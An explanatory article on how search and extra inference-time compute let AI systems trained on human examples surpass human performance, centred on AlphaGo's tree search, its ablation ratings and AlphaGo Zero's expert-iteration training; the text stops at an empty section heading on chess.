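# How search and longer reasoning at inference time can carry AI systems past human-level performance

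## How a system trained on human examples might surpass humans

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation an AI system uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The amount can vary enormously for the same model. A chess program can play the first move it considers or look ahead for an hour. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can answer immediately, write pages of reasoning first, or produce a thousand attempts from which a second program picks one.

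Programs built on models that learned by imitating people have beaten the best humans. Early versions of the Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games (DeepMind, 2017), and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Some game programs start this way, by learning to predict the next move of strong human players, and a language model starts by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. This training rewards matching what people did, including their mistakes, and gives no reward for doing better. Imitation alone therefore seems to limit a system to human quality, and something else must explain how these programs surpassed it.

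### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights a little at a time, and they ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. A Go network takes in the board as a grid of numbers, combines these using the weights through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible move, such as 40 percent for an approach in the corner, 25 percent for a move along the side, and almost nothing for most of the rest. This distribution is the model's *prior*, its output before any looking ahead or checking. If the network learned from human games, the prior is derived from human play and is in effect a guess at what a strong human would play. A language model also has a prior over the next word, and hence over whole answers.

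Playing the prior's top move takes a single run of the network. *Search* means generating and comparing several continuations before choosing one, as a person does when thinking "if I go there she cuts me off, so I had better connect first". Search uses up inference-time compute quickly. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, ran 1,600 simulated continuations for each move of its training games, which took about 0.4 seconds per move (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

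A *verifier* is anything that judges a candidate answer. The rules of Go are a verifier because they determine who won a finished game. A unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the correct output, is also a verifier. So is a second model that scores answers out of ten, though it is less trustworthy.

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each step is easy to predict from the steps before it, while the whole product is harder to predict at once. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

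*Distillation* trains a model to produce in one pass, or with less computation, what a slower or larger system produced. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the example question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A system can split this into the population of Denmark, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, answer each part, and combine the results. One can then train a new model to go straight from the question to the final number, so that its weights hold the benefit of the intermediate steps and it doesn't have to repeat them.

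### Proposing and selecting

Every method of this kind proposes candidates (moves, answers, or next steps in an argument) and selects among them. In a Go program, the prior proposes moves and the look-ahead chooses one. A language model can draft a hundred programs, and unit tests identify the ones to discard. Within a single chain of thought, the model does both in the same text, trying an approach and dropping it when it reaches a contradiction.

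In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by how they use the extra computation. A system can extend one line of reasoning, generate many complete answers to choose from later, or score partial answers and continue only the promising ones. These approaches fail in different ways. For example, a model following one line of reasoning can correct an early misconception only by revising its own reasoning, because it has no other candidate to switch to.

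Selecting a correct answer is often much easier than proposing one, and factorisation is a clear example. Someone looking for the two primes that multiply to 8,051 by trying each prime in order from 2 upwards will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Confirming the answer "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two well-chosen 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a way to recover them from their product on ordinary computers in any usable time.

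When answers are easy to check, a model that rarely solves a problem on one attempt can become part of a strong system by trying many times. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a certain problem on any one attempt. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. Researchers use the word *coverage*, or pass@k, for the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Coverage is useful only if the system can then select a correct answer. Picking one of the 300 answers at random would succeed only 1 percent of the time, while using a checker that never errs would succeed the full 95 percent of the time.

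Real checkers make mistakes, and even a low error rate can greatly reduce accuracy here. If the checker in the example accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones, about three right and three wrong answers pass, and a choice among them is right about half the time. Drawing more attempts does not help, because the numbers of right and wrong answers that pass grow at the same rate. More attempts can even lower accuracy in *best-of-n*, which draws n answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. A larger n gives more chances to find an answer that the verifier overrates, and Hariri and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy first rose with n and then fell.

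Search still depends heavily on the model that proposes candidates. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance of success, 300 attempts will almost certainly all fail. A generator of random letters paired with a perfect checker would eventually produce a correct proof, but not within a human lifetime. Training on human examples makes good candidates likely enough for search to find them. Many tasks also lack an easy way to check candidates. For example, the rules of Go don't score moves in the middle of a game, and there is no automated test for a business plan.

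### Four meanings of "human level"

"Human level" can refer to at least four different standards. The lowest is the performance of a typical person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes measuring this by testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools.

Expert performance is a higher standard, and it usually means the performance of the average specialist. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70 percent, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives 85 to 88 percent for leading models. These scores put the models above the average expert on these questions but don't show how they compare with the best experts. The same paper cites evaluations of agents, systems that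 carry out tasks in many steps, in which the best agents reached only 50 to 70 percent of human performance. Headlines based on these two findings can contradict each other because each finding depends on the test and on which people took it.

A third standard is the best human under the same time limit, which is what a match measures. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo each had two hours on the clock, and a champion with a week for each move would presumably have played better. Such time limits tend to favour the machine, which can run a network a great many times a second.

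The most demanding standard is to surpass everything humans have produced so far. A correct proof of a mathematical problem that nobody had solved meets it, however long it took. In Go, it would mean going beyond what people have worked out over thousands of years of play. This standard also moves the most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that better technology, education and textbooks make people more capable, so the human threshold keeps shifting.

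A system that meets a higher one of these standards on one task may not meet the lower ones on others. A program might solve an open problem through sheer persistence and still be worse than a typical adult at booking a trip. Breadth is a separate matter. *From AGI to ASI* allows that a system at expert level in a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, even if it exceeded that level in none of them. The following sections place each result on this four-part scale only for the task on which researchers measured it.

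### The imitation ceiling

The imitation ceiling is the claim that a system trained to imitate humans cannot perform much better than humans. Silver and colleagues made this claim cautiously in their 2017 paper, writing that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the quality of the demonstrations limits how well the learner can perform, even when it imitates them perfectly.

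There is a simple piece of mathematics behind this. Write $p$ for the distribution of answers that people give to some question and $q$ for the model's distribution. Training by prediction lowers the average of $-\log q(y)$ over human answers $y$, and that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[-\log q(y)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The term $H(p)$, the entropy of the human answers, measures how varied they are, and the model cannot change it. The other term measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so a model gets the best possible score by copying the human distribution exactly. If people answer a question correctly 30 percent of the time, an exact copy does too, and a model that answered correctly more often would get a worse training score.

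But the argument concerns a single answer drawn from the model. If the same exact copy produces ten answers and a perfect checker picks among them, the chance of getting a correct one rises to $1 - 0.7^{10}$, about 97 percent, with no change to the weights. The gain depends on what the 30 percent represents. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance because people know the method but often make mistakes, repetition helps. If 30 percent of people know a fact and the rest have never heard of it, repetition still helps the model, because it has learned from all of them. But if people always solve 30 percent of the problems in a set and never the others, the exact copy gains nothing from more attempts.

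Researchers dispute whether training on human examples limits a model to the level of the people who produced them, even when the model samples only one answer. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model that sometimes outplayed everyone in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.

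A ceiling near human ability would be good news to someone worried about AI. Much of the worry concerns systems so much more capable than their overseers that nobody could judge their work or notice in time that they were pursuing something unwanted. People could still check the work of a system that levels off near human ability. A model that only produces what safe people would produce should also be fairly safe itself. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts this benefit of imitation but treats the ceiling as its basic problem, because there is no reason to expect a model to be more skilled than the people it imitates. The paper proposes having a model predict what people would write in circumstances that have not occurred. This might yield work beyond any human the model has seen, though still nothing that no conceivable human could do.

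*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023) accepts that language models could in theory surpass humans, but expects training on human text to push them that way much less than reinforcement learning does. It draws a comparison with chess and Go, where programs that predict human moves end up weaker than programs trained to win. The essay therefore recommends gaining further capability by chaining many calls to models of about GPT-4's strength, with the reasoning in readable English, instead of training stronger models. This approach uses more inference-time compute, and its safety depends on the assumption that many human-like steps combined stay near human level. AlphaGo also began from predictions of human moves, and it surpassed human players.

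### Three sources of gain

AlphaGo is weaker evidence against that assumption than it looks, because its makers did more than add search to a network trained on human games. In Silver and colleagues' account, the policy network, which gives each move a probability, first learned to predict expert moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A value network, which estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win, learned from games that the policy network played against itself. The search then used both networks during play, and the win over Lee Sedol came from all of these steps together.

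Three sources of improvement contribute to results like this one. The first is more inference on fixed weights, through more search, more attempts or a longer chain of thought. The second is further training, for instance on the outcomes of games or on answers marked right or wrong. The third is training on the output of search, where a model learns to propose at once what it previously needed a search to find. Repeating the cycle, so that a better model improves the search and the better search improves the model, is called *expert iteration*.

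*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes extra computation that leaves no lasting change in the model from updates to the model during use. It separates both from "training-time amortization", its term for gains that arrive only through later offline training, such as distillation. Since a model may be updated during use, whether its weights are fixed has to be checked for each system.

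Comparing the same trained network with and without search shows how much search adds at inference time, apart from training. AlphaGo Zero allows this comparison. Its ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. The fully trained network rated 3,055 when it played its top move with no look-ahead, and 5,185 with search. Because the weights were the same, the 2,130-point difference is due to search at inference time. The 3,055 rating reflects training on the program's own searches and the results of its games, with no human games. The two sources are harder to separate in language models, because a reasoning model writes longer chains of reasoning than its predecessor and has also had more training, and a published score usually mixes the two.

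Whether a superhuman result contradicts the imitation ceiling, the claim that a system that only imitates humans can't surpass them, depends on how the system achieved it. A program that passes human level after training to win doesn't contradict the claim, because it no longer only imitates. A pure imitator that passed human level through search alone would contradict it directly, and the claim would no longer be reassuring, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware could repeat the result without training anything. Training on the output of search falls between these cases. Each round is still imitation, but the system now imitates a player or writer better than the humans who supplied the first examples.

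## AlphaGo's tree search over moves learned from humans, 2015–2016

AlphaGo, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Its search used move probabilities learned from human games, so it is an early test of how much search can improve on moves learned from people. DeepMind also tested the program with parts removed, which lets us estimate how much search and further training each added.

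### Why Go seemed a decade away

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, chess programs search through future moves, prune the lines that obviously involve bad play, and score the positions at the end of the remaining lines with some chess knowledge, such as the value of each piece.

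Neither half of this recipe worked well in Go. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which makes roughly $35^{80}$, or $10^{124}$, possible sequences. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 per game, or roughly $10^{360}$ sequences. Chess programs can't search everything either, but they can stop after some number of moves and count the pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and the safety of a group may depend on a fight on the other side of the board, so nobody had found a good formula for who was ahead.

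In 2006, the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom got around the missing formula with Monte Carlo tree search. His program Crazy Stone judged a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting the wins. Programs of this kind reached strong amateur level, and in 2014 Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom guessed that a win without a head start was maybe ten years away. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui without a head start in October 2015, less than two years after Coulom's guess. Experts had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

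### What the networks learned, and from whom

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using the imitation objective from the previous section. The training set held about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (the top amateur rank there is 9 dan). On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier result.

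AlphaGo played the match with a smaller, faster network than the one that reached 57.0 percent. The match network scored 55.4 percent and took 4.8 milliseconds per position. The more accurate network took 55 milliseconds, because it was larger and averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. When both networks picked moves without search, the slower one won 69 percent of the games. When each served as the prior in AlphaGo's search, it won 5 percent, because the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

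AlphaGo also learned a second, much cruder policy from human games. This *rollout policy* uses only small patterns of stones around the last move and around each candidate move. It matched the human move 24.2 percent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, over a thousand times faster than the policy network. The search uses it to finish games quickly and determine the winner.

DeepMind then copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. After a day and about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

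This stronger policy generated the games used to train the value network, but it did not choose moves in the finished program. The value network rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind first trained it on the human games, and it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the 30 million positions amounted to far fewer independent examples. The researchers therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A single evaluation by the trained value network was nearly as accurate as repeatedly playing out the position with the stronger policy, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

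Of the learned parts in the finished program, only the value network therefore learned from something other than human moves.

### One simulation of the tree search

The search grows a tree from the current position. Each branch is a legal move that leads to a new position. For each branch, the program stores three numbers: the prior probability $P$ from the policy network, the number of visits $N$, and the average value $Q$ of the positions evaluated beneath it. Each simulation updates the tree in four steps.

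The simulation starts with *selection*. Beginning at the root, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score, until it reaches the edge of the tree:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

The $Q$ term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior probability and few visits. It shrinks each time the program visits the move and grows slowly as the program visits other moves. The constant $c$ controls how much the program explores, and in AlphaGo it was 5. At the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it assumes the opponent will reply well.

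In the *expansion* step, AlphaGo added a new position at the edge of the tree once the branch leading to it had more than about 40 visits. It adjusted this threshold to keep its network hardware from falling behind. A quick pattern-based policy supplied temporary priors until the policy network's probabilities were ready to replace them.

*Evaluation* then scores the position in two ways. The value network gives its estimate $v$, and the rollout policy plays both sides to the end of the game, which gives a result $z$ of +1 or −1. The program blends them:

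$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

AlphaGo set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If the value network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, the blended value is −0.4.

The last step, *backup*, carries this result back along the path to the root. For each branch on the path, the search adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the average. A branch with nine visits and a $Q$ of 0.30 that receives −0.4 now has ten visits and a $Q$ of 0.23, so the next simulation is a little less likely to follow it.

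When its time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest $Q$, since an average over a few visits may be high by chance. It keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and continues searching from there on its next turn. The networks' weights stay fixed throughout. The program stores what it finds about a position only in the tree, which it discards after the game.

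### How search overturns a prior

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with policy network priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. On AlphaGo's scale, these values are winning chances of 70, 75 and 95 percent, so the prior ranks the moves from worst to best. Assume also that $c = 1$, every evaluation returns the true value, and unvisited moves start at $Q = 0$.

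Before the first simulation every score is zero, and the program breaks the tie by choosing A, the most likely move. After five visits, A's bonus has shrunk enough for B to overtake it, 0.67 to 0.62, and from then on the two moves share the simulations. C is still unvisited and has no average value, so its score is only its bonus, $0.1\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations. After 36 simulations, 18 each for A and B, the scores are 0.589 for A, 0.595 for B and 0.600 for C. The next simulation tries C and returns a value of 0.9, which raises C's score to 1.2. The program then sends every simulation to C until the 258th. C has the most visits from the 55th simulation, so the program would play C if the search stopped at any point between then and the 258th.

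The wait follows a simple formula. An untried move with prior $P$ has a score of $cP\sqrt{n}$, and the search first visits it when that exceeds the best score $S$ among the other moves:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{S}{cP}\right)^2$$

With $S$ at 0.6 and $P$ at 0.1, this gives the 36 simulations of the example. If C's prior were 0.01 instead, it would take about 2,600. Search can therefore overturn a prior, but the number of simulations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the probability that the prior gave the neglected move. (Here it grows by a factor of about 70 rather than 100, because the bonuses of A and B shrink with more simulations and the score to beat falls to about 0.51.) A larger $c$ reduces the number needed, but the search also spends more simulations on moves whose low priors were correct.

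Real evaluations are noisier than these, and a move's value changes as the tree below it deepens. But the method has no absolute ceiling. Silver and colleagues point out that with UCT, a related selection rule, the search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations goes to infinity. A prior learned from humans affects how long the search takes to find a move that humans overlook, and in a game with $10^{360}$ possible move sequences, that can easily be too long.

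The same arithmetic helps to explain an odd result in the AlphaGo paper. The policy network trained further by reinforcement learning beat the network that imitated human players in over 80 percent of games, yet the imitator guided the search better. Silver and colleagues write that this is presumably because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A player that must move at once loses nothing by putting nearly all its probability on one move, provided the move is good. But a search also depends on the probabilities of the other moves. If further training lowers a sound alternative from 0.1 to 0.01, the number of simulations needed to discover it rises from dozens to thousands. Human players disagree with one another, and a network that faithfully imitates many of them keeps their different choices in the prior, where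 the search can test them. The stronger policy was still better for training the value network, where only the accuracy of the prediction mattered.

### What each part added

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games. Fan Hui won two of the five informal games they also played, which had shorter time limits. The version of AlphaGo used in the match ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs, which run neural networks quickly). It examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had in 1997, but made up for this by choosing and judging them better.

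DeepMind also ran a tournament among Go programs, including versions of AlphaGo with some parts removed, and gave each program 5 seconds per move. All the AlphaGo versions except the distributed one ran on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs.

| Version of AlphaGo | Moves suggested by | Positions judged by | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | policy network | nothing | 1,517 |
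| Search | simple patterns | rollouts | 1,457 |
| Search | simple patterns | value network | 1,655 |
| Search | simple patterns | value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Search | policy network | value network | 2,177 |
| Search | policy network | rollouts | 2,416 |
| Search, all parts | policy network | value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Search, all parts, distributed | policy network | value network and rollouts | 3,140 |

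To read the table one needs the rule that turns rating gaps into winning chances, and the paper has a slip here. It prints the formula with the exponential function, $e^x$, under which a 230-point lead would mean winning 64 percent of games. But the paper itself gives 79 percent for that lead, and this requires a power of ten:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

The tournament results fit this version of the formula better than the printed one. The distributed program was rated 250 points above the single-machine program and won 77 percent of their games. For that gap, this version predicts 81 percent and the printed formula predicts 65 percent.

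Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908 anchors the scale. His strength relative to the programs is very uncertain because it was estimated only from his ten games in October 2015, all against distributed AlphaGo and under different time controls from the tournament's.

The AlphaGo versions most relevant to the imitation ceiling learned only from human games. The policy network alone rated 1,517. Adding tree search and rollouts raised the rating to 2,416, a gain of about 900 points with no change to the weights. This version surpassed every earlier Go program, the best of which, Crazy Stone, rated 1,929. It was still about 490 points below the professional Fan Hui, a gap that corresponds to winning roughly one game in 18.

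The ratings can be roughly converted to amateur ranks. Pachi, rated 1,298, held a rank of 2 dan on KGS, and Crazy Stone held 6 dan. By that measure, the policy network played at around 3 dan without search, well below the 6-to-9-dan players whose moves it had learned to predict. Search raised it to around 8 dan, about the level of those players, but these numbers don't show that it surpassed the best of them.

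Running the all-human version on the distributed system might have narrowed the gap, but DeepMind didn't report trying it. The complete program gained 250 points from that move, and the same gain would have put the all-human version at about 2,670, still short of Fan Hui. The value network added 474 points, which brought the program level with him at 2,890 on one machine. Distributed hardware then raised it to 3,140.

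Each of these gains depends on which other components are present, so they can't be added up. Search with simple patterns and rollouts, at 1,457, was slightly weaker than the policy network without search. Combining the policy network with search and rollouts gave 2,416, far above either. Rollouts alone did better than the value network alone when the policy network suggested the moves, but worse when simple patterns did. In both cases, using the two together beat using either one. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two methods complement each other because the value network was accurate about games between strong but imperfect players, while rollouts gave exact results for games between weak ones.

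DeepMind's scaling test isolates the effect of extra inference more cleanly, because all the weights stay the same. The researchers gave the complete program 2 seconds per move and varied the number of search threads, the lines of simulation that run side by side. The program's rating was 2,203 with one thread, 2,393 with two, 2,564 with four, 2,665 with eight, 2,778 with sixteen, 2,867 with thirty-two and 2,890 with forty. Going from one thread to forty added nearly 700 points, but later doublings added less than early ones, with a gain of 190 points from the first and 89 from the last full one. On the distributed system, going from 176 to 280 GPUs added only 28 points.

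### The Lee Sedol match and move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a top-ranked (9 dan) South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Each player had two hours, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games, then lost the fourth and won the fifth. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running account of the match, called Lee the best player of the past decade. By that description, AlphaGo met the third standard of human level, which is beating the best human under the same time limit. It had already met the expert standard by defeating Fan Hui.

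The program changed in the five months between the matches. According to Silver and colleagues' 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the new version had larger networks that had trained for longer. Its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, instead of games between policy networks, and DeepMind repeated this process several times. The new version also ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. In a later tournament it was rated 3,739, against 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. The published numbers don't show how much of this gain of nearly 600 points came from training and how much from hardware, but it certainly didn't come only from running more search with the old weights.

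AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became the most famous of the match and surprised the expert commentators. Google wrote afterward that, according to its data, the chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000. Google didn't describe the calculation, but the likely source is a network trained to predict human moves.

If the search used a prior that low, the waiting formula gives a rough estimate of when it would first try the move. With $c$ at 5 and a best alternative that had a 55 percent chance of winning, a $Q$ of 0.1, the program would first try a 1-in-10,000 move after at least about 40,000 simulations. The hardware of the Fan Hui match could play out roughly 1,000 games per second on each processor thread, so a large cluster could reach that number within a turn. The search would then have had to keep rating the move highly, which depended on rollouts and on a value network that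 had learned from AlphaGo's own searched games. Move 37 therefore shows that AlphaGo could settle on a move its human examples made very unlikely, but not that search over human examples alone would have found it.

A move that people rarely play may still be within their ability. In the fourth game Lee played move 78, which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo had held a strong position until then. It made a mistake at move 79 and lost the game. One possible cause is the selection rule. AlphaGo chose which of Lee's replies to examine with the same human-derived prior it used for its own moves, so a very unlikely reply would have received very few simulations before Lee played it.

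## Training a game-playing network on its own search, 2017–2024

AlphaGo's search often found better moves than its policy network had proposed, but the program didn't keep them after the game, so it had to repeat the search whenever a similar position came up. In 2017 a group at University College London and DeepMind's own team independently addressed this by training a network to predict what the search would choose, then running the next search with the improved network.

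### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this cycle expert iteration. The *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move in a single run, and the *expert* is a tree search, which is much slower and usually stronger. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches each one and records which moves it rates highest. A new apprentice learns to predict those moves, then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger in the next round.

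The group tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Their first expert was a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each simulated game with random moves. After training on about 400,000 of the expert's choices, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against it without using search. The researchers then used the apprentice network as a prior in the search, which won 97 percent of its games against the plain search. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this was a small disadvantage, since doubling the simulations of the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56 percent.

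What the apprentice learned to predict also mattered. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move the expert chose and another on the share of visits the expert gave each move. The two networks predicted the expert's choice about equally often, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so training penalises the network little for confusing them and more for errors where one move is clearly better. The visit shares also keep some probability on moves the expert considered but didn't play, which later searches may need.

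Within a single round, the new apprentice is not expected to become stronger than the expert. This limit rises each round because the expert improves too. In the Hex experiments, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program learned without any human games. When both programs used 10,000 simulations a move, it won 75 percent of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. It still won 59 percent when MoHex used 100,000. A newer MoHex, about 250 points stronger on a larger board, was not available for a match.

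### The loss function of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero applied the same cycle to Go with about 100,000 times more training computation, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. It replaced AlphaGo's separate networks with one that takes in the board and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. It used no rollouts and started from random weights.

For every move of a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, using nearly the same selection rule as AlphaGo. It stored the search's preferences as a distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how many visits each move had received. When the game ended, it labelled each position with the result $z$, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to lower this loss:

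$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player loses, the penalty is $(-1-0.2)^2$, or 1.44. Over many similar positions, the value with the lowest total penalty is the average result, which is 0.2 if the player wins 60 percent of the time and loses the rest.

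The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ is the prediction loss of imitation learning, with the search in place of the human player. In the earlier example, the prior for moves A, B and C was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 200 simulations, the search had visited A and B 18 times each and C, the best move, 164 times, so $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82. The loss is 2.04 for the old prior and falls to its minimum of 0.60 when the network's probabilities match $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. A search guided by the old prior needed 37 simulations to try C, but with the new prior it would try C immediately and have more time to look further ahead. The network also carries some of this improvement over to similar positions, which a stored search tree can't do.

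The term $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by $c = 0.0001$. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games.

Training a network on its own search can reinforce the network's mistakes. If the prior gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never visit it, and training on that search then lowers the probability further. In the example, the search first tried a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 2,600 simulations, more than AlphaGo Zero ran for a move. DeepMind therefore mixed random noise into the prior for the current position, with a weight of 25 percent, so that the search might try any move. To keep the games varied, the program also chose each of the first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to the move's visits. A new network generated training games only if it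 won more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best network so far.

### What the network absorbed

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the Seoul match. It won 100–0, using 4 TPUs against the older program's 48. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days on 29 million games. The ratings given earlier, 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, are for this larger version.

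Training can build much of the benefit of search into the network itself. The 2017 network rated 3,055 with a single run per move. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 rated 3,144 in the same tournament, searching for 5 seconds a move on 176 GPUs. The 89-point gap means the 2017 network alone would win about 37 percent of their games. The 2015 policy network without search rated 1,517 and would hardly ever have won a game against that AlphaGo.

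Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the new network was also better designed. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same games, the new type of layer raised the rating by over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks raised it by about another 600. They measured these gains with search, so the gains for the network alone may differ, but a network of the 2015 design would presumably have learned less from the search.

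Even the better design left a gap of 2,130 Elo points between the network alone and the network with search, which implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. This is partly because a single run of the network always does the same amount of computation, however hard the position. In 5 seconds, at the pace of the training games, the search could run about 20,000 simulations from the current position. The network is also trained to match its own search, which gets stronger whenever the network improves. If the network ever matched the search exactly, searching would add almost nothing, but after 40 days it was still far from doing so.

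The December 2017 blog post *truth from zero* puts a rating of 5,185 over 1,500 points above the best human players. That would place them a little below 3,700, some 600 points above the raw network's 3,055. The comparison is rough because the top players had very few games against programs, but it suggests that even a network trained on superhuman play needed search to beat the best humans.

### The same search with a human-trained network

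In a test directly relevant to the imitation ceiling, DeepMind also trained a second network of the same design to predict the human moves and results in the KGS games. It used nearly the same loss function and gave the network the same search as AlphaGo Zero. On a chart of the three-day run, this player's strength remains below that of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero passed the human-trained player within the first 24 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours.

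The human-trained network predicted human moves better, matching 54.3 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. AlphaGo Zero's network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. These errors come from the paper's table; its text reverses the comparison. With the same amount of search, guidance from human moves and results therefore produced weaker play than guidance from the program's own games.

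The test shows that, with only 0.4 seconds of search per move, the network trained on human data fell short of AlphaGo Lee, and that replacing this data with self-play removed the limit. It doesn't prove that a human-derived prior keeps a program below the best humans. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1, so a somewhat weaker program might still have been his equal. More time per move would presumably also have helped the network trained on human data.

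Starting from human games did no lasting harm if the network then trained on its own search. AlphaGo Master learned from human games before training this way. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017 and had an Elo rating of 4,858, over 1,100 points higher than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also used rollouts and hand-designed inputs, so its human start may not explain the difference. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the new method as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Master's playing strength does not seem to have been constrained by those limits either.

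### Chess without search

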